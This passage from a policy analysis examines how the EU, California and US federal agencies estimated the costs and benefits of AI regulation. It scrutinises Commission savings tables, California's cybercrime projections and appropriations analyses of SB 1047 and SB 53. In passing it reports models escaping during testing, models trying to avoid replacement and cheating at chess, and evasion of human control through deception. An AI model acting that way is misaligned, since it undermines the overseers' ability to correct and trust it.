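It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. The Commission promised guidance on this exemption in November 2025, but the examples it gave were medicines and medical devices. If the lawyers are right, the Act does much less about loss of control than its preamble suggests, because a model can escape before anyone sells it. An estimate of the Act's benefits would then have to leave out most of the risk from internal testing.

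*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could help whoever next tries to value catastrophic risk, because they would show how often models get out of control, though not how often an escape would lead to mass harm.

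The Future Society and two other groups have urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. That would require more public staff. In 2021 the Commission expected the whole Act to need about ten people at EU level. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office now has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on safety.

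### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed to amend it through an omnibus, a bill that changes several laws at once. The bill was part of a drive to cut red tape. It left the duties on general-purpose models mostly unchanged. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late.

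The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on the grounds that they were "technical in nature" and that there were no options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, since the Commission could have compared delays of different lengths, or at least compared its delay with no delay. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a European Parliament committee, distinguishes the package's administrative simplification from a "more substantive recalibration of safeguards".

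In place of an assessment, Commission staff wrote a working document with a table of savings. The version below shortens it.

| Change | Calculation | Claimed saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler documents for firms just above the small-business limit | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
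| End the duty on firms to make sure staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |
| Move supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| **Total** | | **€297–433 million** |

Even at the high end, more than half of the total comes from the third row, where the €1,000 figure is a guess. In a Commission survey, 36% of respondents put the yearly cost at €10,000 or less. The Commission reasoned that the average must be much lower, since large firms were over-represented and many companies would train their staff anyway.

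The second row takes the Commission's 2021 cost estimate and adds 34%, the extra that firms would supposedly pay if they had to comply without standards. This also comes from the survey, which had 44 responses. A fifth of those who answered the question expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% a rise of 20–50%. The rest could not say. Taking 80% for the first group and the midpoints for the other two gives

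20% × 80 + 13.33% × 65 + 26.67% × 35 ≈ 34,

which works only if the remaining 40% of respondents count as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give 57%. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question, so neither figure is worth much.

The Commission listed this saving as recurring every year, but it would end once the standards were ready. The delay lasts at most sixteen months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI inside regulated products.

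The table also no longer matches the law. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the deal with the proposal, shows that the negotiators kept the registration duty but simplified its content. They also kept a binding duty on AI training, but firms now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, not guarantee a result. Without those two rows, the claimed saving falls to between €74 million and €210 million a year, plus whatever the softer training duty saves.

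The negotiators also added rules, including a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent and a duty on suppliers of AI components to agree in writing what help they will give. According to A&O Shearman, neither was in any institution's position before the final talks. The Commission's November analysis could not have covered them, so they were adopted without their own assessment, as the general-purpose model duties had been on a larger scale.

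The European Commission's two documents differ on whether the delay would reduce protection. In the proposal, the Commission wrote that it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. In the staff document, published the same day, it accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for those rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. It expected no change in safety, since the same systems would eventually have to meet the same requirements. But the delay will still leave people without those protections for a year or more.

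The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted savings and ignored nearly everything else. Under the Commission's own manual, analysts should compare savings with lost benefits and indirect costs. The paper's best example is ending registration, which would have saved each firm €100 but made it harder for authorities to see which companies had declared their own systems exempt.

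The Commission estimated that compliance and verification would cost up to €600 million a year with standards and up to €804 million without them. On those high-end figures, the law and its delay are both justified only if a year of the rules brings more than €600 million in benefits, which makes them worth having, but less than €804 million, which makes applying them on time a mistake. If safety were the only benefit, that range would be equivalent to preventing about 170 to 230 deaths a year. The range would be wider if the rules also protected people less well without standards and trained assessors, which is plausible. The Commission hinted at this when it called timely application unworkable, but it did not estimate how much protection would be lost by delaying the rules or by applying them without standards.

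## California's economic assessment of its automated decision-making rules

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 to enforce the state's consumer privacy law, assessed a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity. Unlike the European Commission and the British government, it included prevented harm in its totals. It estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and save $66.3 billion in 2036 alone. The savings, by far the largest number in the assessment, come entirely from reducing cybercrime, for which the FBI keeps records of losses. The agency put no money value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules, and it did not consider catastrophic harm.

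### The draft rules

The draft had four parts with a cost:

- **Automated decisions.** A firm that used software to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, would have to tell them beforehand, explain the result on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Similar duties applied to "extensive profiling", which included targeting advertisements at people based on their behaviour.
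- **Risk assessments.** Before selling personal data or using it to train certain AI systems, a firm would have to weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. If the risks were greater, it could not go ahead.
- **Cybersecurity audits.** Data brokers and larger firms that handle many people's data would need an independent audit every year.
- **Updates to existing privacy rules.** Mobile apps, for example, would need a link to the firm's privacy policy inside the app.

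The agency expected the package's costs and benefits together to exceed $4 billion in the first year, above the $50 million threshold for a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment. Economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). The state's Department of Finance, which comments on such assessments, requires them to use a baseline that matches its own forecasts for the Californian economy and, where possible, to compare the proposal with one weaker and one stricter alternative.

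### From working hours to $3.5 billion

No database lists the firms that the privacy law covers, so the economists estimated the number. They counted 24,667 firms with yearly revenue above about $28 million and 27,659 smaller firms in industries that handle a lot of personal data, or 52,326 in total. They assumed that each of these smaller firms handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households, which surely makes the count too high. They estimated that leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would reduce the count of smaller firms by about four fifths.

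Like the European and British assessments, California's calculates most costs by multiplying hours by a wage. For a firm with revenue below $100 million, an audit would take 750 hours at $75 an hour, or $56,250. For one with revenue above $1 billion, it would take 1,250 hours at $290 an hour, or $362,500. These figures came from conversations with industry experts.

The estimate for automated decisions had much less behind it. The economists had no data on how many firms use such technology, so they averaged three guesses: 25%, 50% and 100% of the firms under the privacy law. They assumed about 300 hours of a software developer's time per firm, at $91.14 an hour:

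52,326 × 58.3% × 300 × $91.14 ≈ $835 million.

| Part of the package | Firms | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards | Benefit in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $2.05 billion | $308–615 million | Yes, jointly with risk assessments |
| Automated decisions | 13,082–52,326 | $835 million | $125–250 million | None |
| Updates to existing rules | 52,326 | $369 million | None | None |
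| Risk assessments | 13,082–52,326 | $207 million | $31–62 million | Yes, jointly with audits |
| **Total** | **52,326** | **$3.46 billion** | **$464–927 million** | |

Over ten years the costs add up to $9.725 billion, without discounting.

The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a critique from two consultants, Genest and Williams (2024), whose *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* argue that these costs are far too low. The economists had left out firms with no physical presence in California, although tens of thousands of them sell to Californians. They had also counted wages without benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which add 30% or more. And they had priced the programming needed to let people opt out of automated decisions, but not the staff who would then have to make those decisions by hand. The last objection is the most serious for the AI part of the package,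 because that work would recur every year. (The draft did let some firms offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out, but that takes staff too.)

The estimated cost of risk assessments is low because the economists counted most of the work as business as usual. They acknowledged that a full assessment usually occupies several people for months, but attributed only 120 hours of that work to the rule, or $6,768 per firm. They reasoned that laws against unfair business practices already implicitly require firms to weigh harm to consumers against benefits, so the new work is mostly record-keeping. Genest and Williams point out that, in the same document, the economists attribute an enormous fall in cybercrime to risk assessments and audits. If firms already do nearly all of this work, recording it should not prevent much crime.

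### From $3.5 billion to 98,000 jobs

A standardized assessment must also estimate effects on jobs, investment and the state's output. The economists estimated these with a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations describing how households, firms and governments trade with each other, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand. Their model divides California's economy into 50 sectors. They ran it for 2027 to 2036 without the rules, ran it again with the rules' direct costs and benefits added, and reported the difference.

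In the model, a first-year cost of $3.5 billion leads to a $31 billion fall in investment, a $27 billion fall in the state's economic output and 98,000 fewer jobs. This is because compliance costs reduce profits, lower profits reduce saving, and the model requires investment to equal saving. In later years the same mechanism raises investment, because firms and households save the money they no longer lose to criminals. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency forecast 233,000 additional jobs and $261 billion more investment by 2036.

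The agency's notice misleadingly describes the first-year effect as the "elimination" of 98,000 jobs. The figure is relative to a growing baseline, so it mostly means jobs that firms would not create, and it is less than half a percent of employment. The later gains are also relative to the baseline, and they depend entirely on the cybercrime estimate.

The Department of Finance made four comments:

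- The assessment's percentages implied that California collects about $2 trillion a year in taxes, roughly ten times too much.
- The ratio of the state's output to its tax revenue, historically about 16 to 1, rose to 46 to 1 by 2036 without explanation.
- The assessment called a 5.5% fall in investment "small", and then projected a rise of nearly 36%. The department wanted to know why the effects were so large.
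- The assessment should say more about which industries would lose jobs.

The agency blamed the first two problems on incorrect baseline data in one table, which it corrected. On investment, it explained the link between saving and investment and admitted that it had "optimistically" assumed firms would reinvest all their savings in California. That explains the direction of the effect better than its size, since it is hard to see how a $3.5 billion cost could reduce saving by $31 billion.

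### Putting a price on cybercrime

The economists started with losses that Californians had reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023. They picked seven crimes that audits and risk assessments might reduce, including ransomware, corporate data breaches and business email compromise, in which criminals take over a firm's email account to redirect payments. They then made three assumptions:

- **Growth.** Losses from each crime would keep growing at their past average rate. Reported losses from all seven would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036.
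- **Reporting.** Victims report only 20% of losses, so true losses are five times as large.
- **Effectiveness.** The rules would reduce losses by 12.6%.

The benefit is the product of these numbers:

2027: $2.4 billion × 5 × 12.6% ≈ $1.5 billion
2036: $105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% ≈ $66.3 billion.

Genest and Williams found a mistake in the growth rates. The economists divided each crime's total percentage increase by the number of years, then compounded that simple average into the future. Losses from business email compromise, for example, rose about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023, which is a compound rate of 24.29% a year. The economists used 44.77%, which would have produced a rise of more than 13-fold over the same seven years. Correcting the rates for all seven crimes reduces projected reported losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

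The 20% reporting rate comes from an FBI finding about victims of a single ransomware group, Hive. The economists applied it to all seven crimes because they had no other figure. According to Genest and Williams, ransomware made up only about 1% of the losses in 2023. The rate is also a share of victims rather than of dollars lost, so if people mostly fail to report small losses, multiplying reported losses by five greatly overstates the total.

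The 12.6% figure is even weaker. It comes from an IBM survey in which organisations with a high level of noncompliance with security regulations paid $560,000 more per data breach than the average organisation. This difference may have other causes, such as bad management. Using the figure also contradicts the assessment's baseline, in which every firm already complies with existing law. The economists cited two academic studies in support, but Genest and Williams note that one did not measure the quality of audits, and the other found no evidence that good audits lead to fewer successful attacks.

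The benefit estimate also assumes that all 52,326 firms would carry out a risk assessment, while the cost estimate assumes that an average of 58% would. If the audits alone were effective, the first-year benefit would be $734 million instead of $1.5 billion. The agency budgeted half of one analyst's time to review the documents that firms submit. With more than 77,000 certifications expected a year, that leaves about 45 seconds for each, so a firm that did a careless audit would probably not be caught.

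The package may still pass a cost-benefit test. Correcting the growth rates cuts the ten-year savings from about $186 billion to roughly $26 billion, still well above the cost of $9.7 billion. At the corrected rates, the rules would break even if they reduced cybercrime losses by just under 5%. But if victims actually report more than about half of their losses, even a 12.6% reduction would not cover the cost. The result therefore depends on a reporting rate taken from the victims of one criminal group.

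The Department of Finance did not question any of these three assumptions in its four comments, although the growth error is the main reason for the investment boom that puzzled the department. The agency published its notice three weeks after the date on the Chamber's critique and still gave the $66.3 billion figure.

### How the rules shrank

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) told the agency that the draft rules went beyond the privacy law and intruded on decisions that belonged to the legislature and the governor. In November 2024, board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for the privacy law, cast the only vote against starting the formal rulemaking process because he thought the draft reached well beyond privacy. According to CalChamber, Governor Newsom and about two dozen legislators also suggested changes in spring 2025.

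Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval* describes how the agency narrowed the rules considerably in May 2025. The earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, while the final rules cover only technology that substantially replaces one. The change probably excludes software that ranks job applicants for a manager who then makes her own decision. The agency also removed references to AI and dropped the rules on advertising that uses a firm's own data about its customers.

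EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that the new definition left out many harmful uses and wanted it to include systems that merely assist a human decision. The agency made no further substantive changes, and its board approved the rules unanimously in July.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency estimated the narrower rules would cost $4.835 billion over ten years, half the original figure. In the original assessment, the automated-decision rules accounted for about $2.5 billion of the ten-year cost and none of the monetised benefit. Cutting them back was therefore bound to improve the totals, regardless of how much protection people lost. The agency described the rules' benefits at length, including less discrimination in hiring and more control over personal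 data, but found no data to estimate their monetary value.

Stricter rules were at a similar disadvantage. The economists estimated that the stricter alternative would raise first-year costs from $3.5 billion to $6.4 billion. They gave it the same monetised benefit because they calculated benefits from the number of firms, not from what each firm had to do. They expected the stricter version to reduce risk further but had no way to show it.

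The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, with some requirements phasing in over several years (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*). Firms that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the requirements for that use from 1 January 2027 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*). The costs and savings are therefore still forecasts.

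### Why catastrophe was outside the calculation

It was reasonable for the agency to omit catastrophic harm, because these rules aim to prevent firms from using people's data in ways those people cannot see or control. The benefits it did not price are similar, such as less discrimination and less of the fear and stress that follow identity theft or a data breach. A model that helps someone make a pathogen need not process anyone's personal information, and the risk assessments cover only harm to consumers' privacy. California's legislature has dealt with catastrophic AI risk in separate bills, for which its staff analyse mainly the effect on public budgets.

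The cybercrime calculation could not easily have included a catastrophe. It multiplies past losses by a growth rate, so it projects zero losses from any type of attack that has never happened. The agency did unintentionally project losses on a catastrophic scale. With the growth error and the multiplication by five, cybercrime would cost Californians more than $520 billion in 2036, about as much as the state's professional and business services sector produces today. Genest and Williams object that businesses could not survive such losses and would act long before then, with or without new rules.

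The agency was willing to use very uncertain numbers in its cybercrime estimate. It started with a figure for harm from FBI records, then applied a reporting rate from one ransomware group and an effectiveness rate from a survey that did not study audits. It called the result conservative, although these assumptions affected it far more than the FBI figure did. The agency did not attempt a similar estimate for discrimination by automated systems, where it would also have had to guess the initial amount of harm.

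## What California's budget analysts said about frontier AI bills

Unlike California's privacy agency, the state's legislators don't have to estimate the benefits of their rules or the costs to businesses. For SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, their two bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the official estimates came from the appropriations committees' fiscal analyses. By those estimates, SB 1047 would have cost the state roughly $13 million to $20 million a year, and SB 53 costs a few million. Neither figure includes developers' spending or the value of preventing a disaster.

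### What a fiscal analysis counts

A California bill goes first to policy committees, which consider its merits. If it affects state finances, it then goes to the appropriations committee of each chamber. Staff there ask state agencies what they would need to carry out the bill, and note which fund the money would come from. For the AI bills, this was mostly the General Fund, the state's main account.

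This kind of analysis counts effects on the state budget, so it mostly leaves out the effects of requirements on companies. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year. Developers would have paid the auditor, so the fee is not a state cost. If an audit led a developer to fix a dangerous model, the analysis would not count the lives saved either, because no agency has a budget line for them. It would count only the time state employees spend reading audit reports, which could amount to part of one person's salary even though the requirement might cost companies millions and prevent a pandemic.

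The committees also have little time for anything more ambitious. CalMatters' transcript *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) shows that the Senate committee had 99 bills on its agenda on 6 May 2024. All but three were candidates for the suspense file, where costly bills wait until the committee decides on them together. SB 1047 was among the candidates, and the committee voted 7–0 that day to place it on the file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

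CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) describes these twice-yearly decisions as somewhat opaque because a committee can stop a bill without much public debate. The state had a budget deficit that August, and Anna Caballero, the chair of the Senate committee, said its members had looked for less expensive bills and for amendments that would cut costs. She called the process "inexact". A few million dollars of state spending can therefore endanger a bill.

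### SB 1047 and the division that disappeared

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test each model, be able to shut it down, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have created the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certificates of compliance, accredit auditors and issue guidance, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

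The Senate Appropriations Committee gave few figures in May. It reported "significant" costs for the Department of Technology and unknown costs for the courts. Its most specific estimate was that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year jailing people who lied on the certificates, which developers would have signed under penalty of perjury. This looks too high, since only a handful of companies would have had to file certificates.

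The Assembly Appropriations Committee had better figures by 7 August. A new version of the bill on 19 August removed the division, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the revised costs for the floor vote.

| | With the division (7 August) | Without it (22 August) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | $5–10 million a year | Unknown but potentially significant |
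| CalCompute | $7.5 million in the first year, then $7.4 million a year | Potentially significant, if the legislature funds it |
| Department of Justice | High hundreds of thousands to low millions a year | Unknown but potentially significant |
| Courts | Depends on the number of cases | Depends on the number of cases |

CalCompute accounts for between a third and just over half of the August total, but its main purpose was to give more people access to computing power, so the total considerably overstates the cost of the safety rules. The estimate for CalCompute looks far too low. Its first year consists of $508,000 for two temporary posts, $6 million for consultants and $1 million for training state employees. The estimate has no line for chips, electricity or a building, although the bill called for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform".

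The committee treated the division as a cost to the General Fund, and the appropriations analysis does not mention the fees that the same version of the bill let the division charge developers. An analysis from June describes these fees as enough to cover the division's reasonable costs. If they had worked as intended, taxpayers would have paid little or nothing for the division in the long run.

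Removing the division affected more than one of the bill's costs. Developers would now send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, without the threat of a perjury charge. A nine-member board would approve regulations written by an existing agency. A consortium would draw up a plan for CalCompute, which would not be built yet. These changes probably made the bill cheaper for the state, but nobody estimated the savings, so legislators had less information about the cost of the final bill than about the cost of the previous version.

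Senators had even worse information. The Senate floor analysis of 28 August, written for the vote on the final text, still listed the jail costs for perjury and $5 million to $10 million a year for the division. An October update, written after the governor vetoed the bill, repeated both.

The amendment also shows how an estimate that counts only costs can affect a safety bill. Dropping the division saved up to $10 million a year, which was a pure gain on the appropriations committee's terms, but it also removed the office whose staff would have specialised in reading developers' certificates. Whether the saving was worth it depends on how many dangers those staff would have caught that the Attorney General's lawyers would miss, which neither appropriations committee had any reason to consider. The staff might have caught very few such dangers, because the state expected trouble hiring AI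 specialists when private employers often paid two or three times as much.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and did not mention the cost to the state in his veto message. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

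Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom's two main objections are claims about the bill's benefits and costs. SB 1047 would have prevented little harm if most of the danger comes from small models, and testing all large models wastes money if they are mostly harmless. An impact assessment could have examined both claims, for example by estimating what share of the risk came from models above the bill's threshold. The legislature had not produced one, and Newsom offered no estimate of his own.

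He opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), a paper on a California Chamber of Commerce website, gives the same count, taken from a *Forbes* list of promising private companies. The paper suggests that firms might find it attractive to move to other states. If they did, the state would lose tax revenue. The Assembly's fiscal estimates for SB 1047 omit both this potential loss and income from fines, which could have reached $10 million for a first offence involving a model that cost $100 million to train.

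### SB 53 and the $2.5 million plan

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of their recommendations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not specify which tests developers must run or when they must hold a model back.

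The Assembly Appropriations Committee published its estimates on 20 August 2025. In early September, Wiener narrowed the bill to address opposition, and the committee revised its estimates, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its floor analysis.

| | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | At least low hundreds of thousands, if it hires staff to enforce the law |
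| Office of Emergency Services | None | Low millions a year, plus set-up costs |
| Department of Technology | None | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Planning CalCompute | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |
| Running CalCompute at the University of California | Unknown but potentially significant | Unknown but potentially significant |
| Labor Commissioner | Unknown but potentially significant | Unknown but potentially significant |
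| Courts | About $1,000 per hour in a courtroom | About $1,000 per hour in a courtroom |

The $2.5 million is for a report on how to set up the cluster. The Government Operations Agency, which would manage the work, told the committee that the money would pay for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff, but could not break the sum down. The committee itself guessed the cost at between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars. It noted that the agency had left out the consortium members' travel and other expenses, which would come to tens of thousands of dollars at most.

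The bill's most exact cost estimate is for the report planning CalCompute, but what follows the report could cost much more. SB 53 directs the consortium to try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which would then have to run it. The committee could not say what that would cost or how much private donors might contribute.

The September amendments mostly shifted costs from one agency to another. In August, the Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff to receive and investigate incident reports and enforce the law, and said it could not do this without extra money. The amendments then gave the job of receiving incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, whose costs may well exceed what the Justice Department saved.

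Other amendments mattered more to developers and the public but hardly affected the estimates. Wiener dropped the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The audits might have been the bill's most expensive requirement for developers, and the most useful one for checking whether they followed their own frameworks. The audits affected the August fiscal analysis only because the Attorney General would have had to summarise the results each year.

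Neither analysis gives a figure for compliance costs. The closest evidence is in the letters quoted in the floor analysis, which give no figures either. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that it and many other frontier companies already did what the bill required. That suggests most of the compliance work would happen without the bill, so the added cost would be low. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote of "significant costs" for responsible developers. The two sides probably had different costs in mind, since the trade groups also objected to the fines, the quarterly reports on internal models and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

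A fuller estimate could have come later if an agency had written a major regulation under SB 53, because the agency would have had to assess the regulation's benefits as well as its costs. But the September amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to decide by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations each year. If legislators act on them, they will need to pass another bill, which will get its own fiscal analysis.

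### The 2026 ballot initiative

Californians can also propose laws and put them to a public vote. Before supporters collect signatures, the Legislative Analyst, who advises the legislature on the budget, and the governor's Director of Finance estimate how the measure would affect public finances. On 20 January 2026, they sent the Attorney General their estimate for initiative 25-0034A1, which went much further than SB 53.

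The proposal would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven members. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), companies would have to submit plans for protecting the public against harms such as job losses and loss of human control. The commission could refuse or revoke a company's annual certification, fine it up to 20% of its revenue from California and, in some circumstances, delay an increase in a system's capabilities. Some wilful violations would carry two to six years in prison.

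The analysts expected the commission and related enforcement to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, several times their colleagues' estimate for SB 53. Fees, yearly charges and penalties would generally cover this. The yearly charge could reach 0.5% of a company's California revenue. At that rate, the regulated companies would need a combined $6 billion in California revenue for the charge to raise $30 million. The state could lend the commission up to $10 million to get started, which the commission would repay with interest.

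Funding the commission through fees shifts its cost to companies but doesn't reduce it. An impact assessment would count the commission's $30 million regardless of who paid it, and add what companies spent on their plans and lost through delays. A fiscal analysis shows almost no net cost when fees cover the commission's spending. This may be a good reason to fund a regulator through fees, but it does little to show whether the regulator is worth having.

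Unlike the Assembly's estimates for the two bills, the letter covers taxes. The analysts wrote that companies might change their research, investment or hiring in California because of the measure, which could affect profits, jobs and therefore revenue. They called this uncertain and gave no amount. Anthropic alone was worth more than a trillion dollars by late 2026, so the effect could easily be larger than the commission's whole budget, for instance in a year when many employees sold shares.

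It is unclear whether the initiative's supporters ever gathered the signatures they needed to put it on the ballot.

### Harm in one committee, money in another

The policy committees wrote about catastrophe at far greater length. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from AI company employees warning of possible human extinction, and quoted the extinction warning again when it praised the bill. It called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create "exorbitant costs" for start-ups. Under fiscal effects, it wrote only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", meaning an appropriations committee would have to review it.

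The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 has much more evidence. It describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots helped students without specialised training identify four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also describes an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and the system generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. Other examples are models that tried to avoid replacement or cheated at chess.

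These examples show that some dangerous capabilities exist, at least in a laboratory, but they don't provide an estimate of expected harm. That would also require judging how often a person with a list of pathogens would try to make one, how often they would succeed, and how many people would die. The committee wrote that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue AI, partly because there is little evidence so far, and it quoted a warning that waiting for more evidence could make prevention impossible.

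The committee also took one useful step towards an economic analysis. Newsom's experts had recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines, which is the same idea as measuring a rule against a baseline. The committee answered that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide them through making a new one. This explains why the added risk is above zero. To value SB 53, the committee would also have needed to estimate the added risk and how much of it a published safety framework would remove.

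In both 2024 and 2025, the appropriations committee wrote that the policy committees had discussed the case for regulation "thoroughly", and it analyzed state spending instead. Each committee kept to its role, with the policy committees identifying catastrophic harm and the appropriations committees estimating state spending. No official document on either bill considered the two together, so legislators had to do so themselves.

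### Whether disasters belong in a state budget

After a major cyberattack or epidemic, California would pay for emergency workers, hospitals and repairs, and collect less tax. None of the estimates for SB 53, SB 1047 or the initiative includes savings from making those costs less likely. The omission is most striking for the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53's analysts estimated what the office would spend on reading incident reports but not what it might save by responding to fewer disasters.

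The expected savings could be large enough to matter. If an attack would cost the state $300 million in emergency spending and lost revenue, and SB 53 lowered the annual chance of one by a percentage point, the expected saving would be $3 million a year, about as much as the office may spend on its new duties. If a pandemic would cost the state $50 billion, lowering its annual chance by one in ten thousand would save an expected $5 million a year.

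The rules do not obviously forbid counting savings from a lower risk of disaster. For initiatives, the Elections Code requires an estimate of any increase or decrease in state and local costs or revenue, and a lower risk would seem to count as a decrease in expected costs. For bills, none of the committees' documents cites a rule against counting such savings.

The practical objection is that a legislature with a deficit has to find money this year, and an expected saving of $3 million can't fund this year's spending. In most years no disaster would happen with or without the law, and the law would leave the state a few million dollars poorer. A sponsor trying to get an expensive bill off the suspense file would also have a strong reason to push for a high guess at the probability of disaster.

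Analysts already list costs that may never arise. They wrote that lawsuits under SB 53 could put pressure on court budgets, although nobody knows how many there will be and California does not fund its courts according to their workload. They could describe the cost of a disaster that the law might prevent in the same way, as "unknown but potentially significant", without estimating a figure.

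## Burden estimates in US federal rules on frontier models and chips

Federal agencies have to estimate how much time companies spend giving the government information, which California's budget analysts leave out. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Four months later it issued a much larger rule, on exports of AI chips and models to nearly every country.

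The bureau justified both rules partly by the danger of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but did not estimate the value of preventing either. The reporting rule never took effect, and the government stopped enforcing the chip rule before companies had to comply. Since June 2026, the government has restricted particular models case by case, apparently without publishing any estimate of costs or benefits.

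### Quarterly reports on the largest models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have made the reporting regular.

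A company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- train a model using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between its machines.

At full speed, such a cluster would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days. Real training is slower, but the bureau would have learned who could train a model that large, even if they had no plans to.

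Each quarter the company would have emailed the bureau a notice of these activities. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered training plans, protection against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

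The proposal would have required companies to share test results but not to run tests. A company could have avoided sharing unfavorable results by testing less, which would have reduced both its paperwork and the rule's benefits.

### What the 5,000 hours include

The bureau thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. Each would have spent about 333 hours a year on reporting if there were 15, or a sixth of one full-time job, and 1,000 hours if there were five. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow as AI advanced, although it could limit the growth by raising the thresholds. It gave no estimate for later years.

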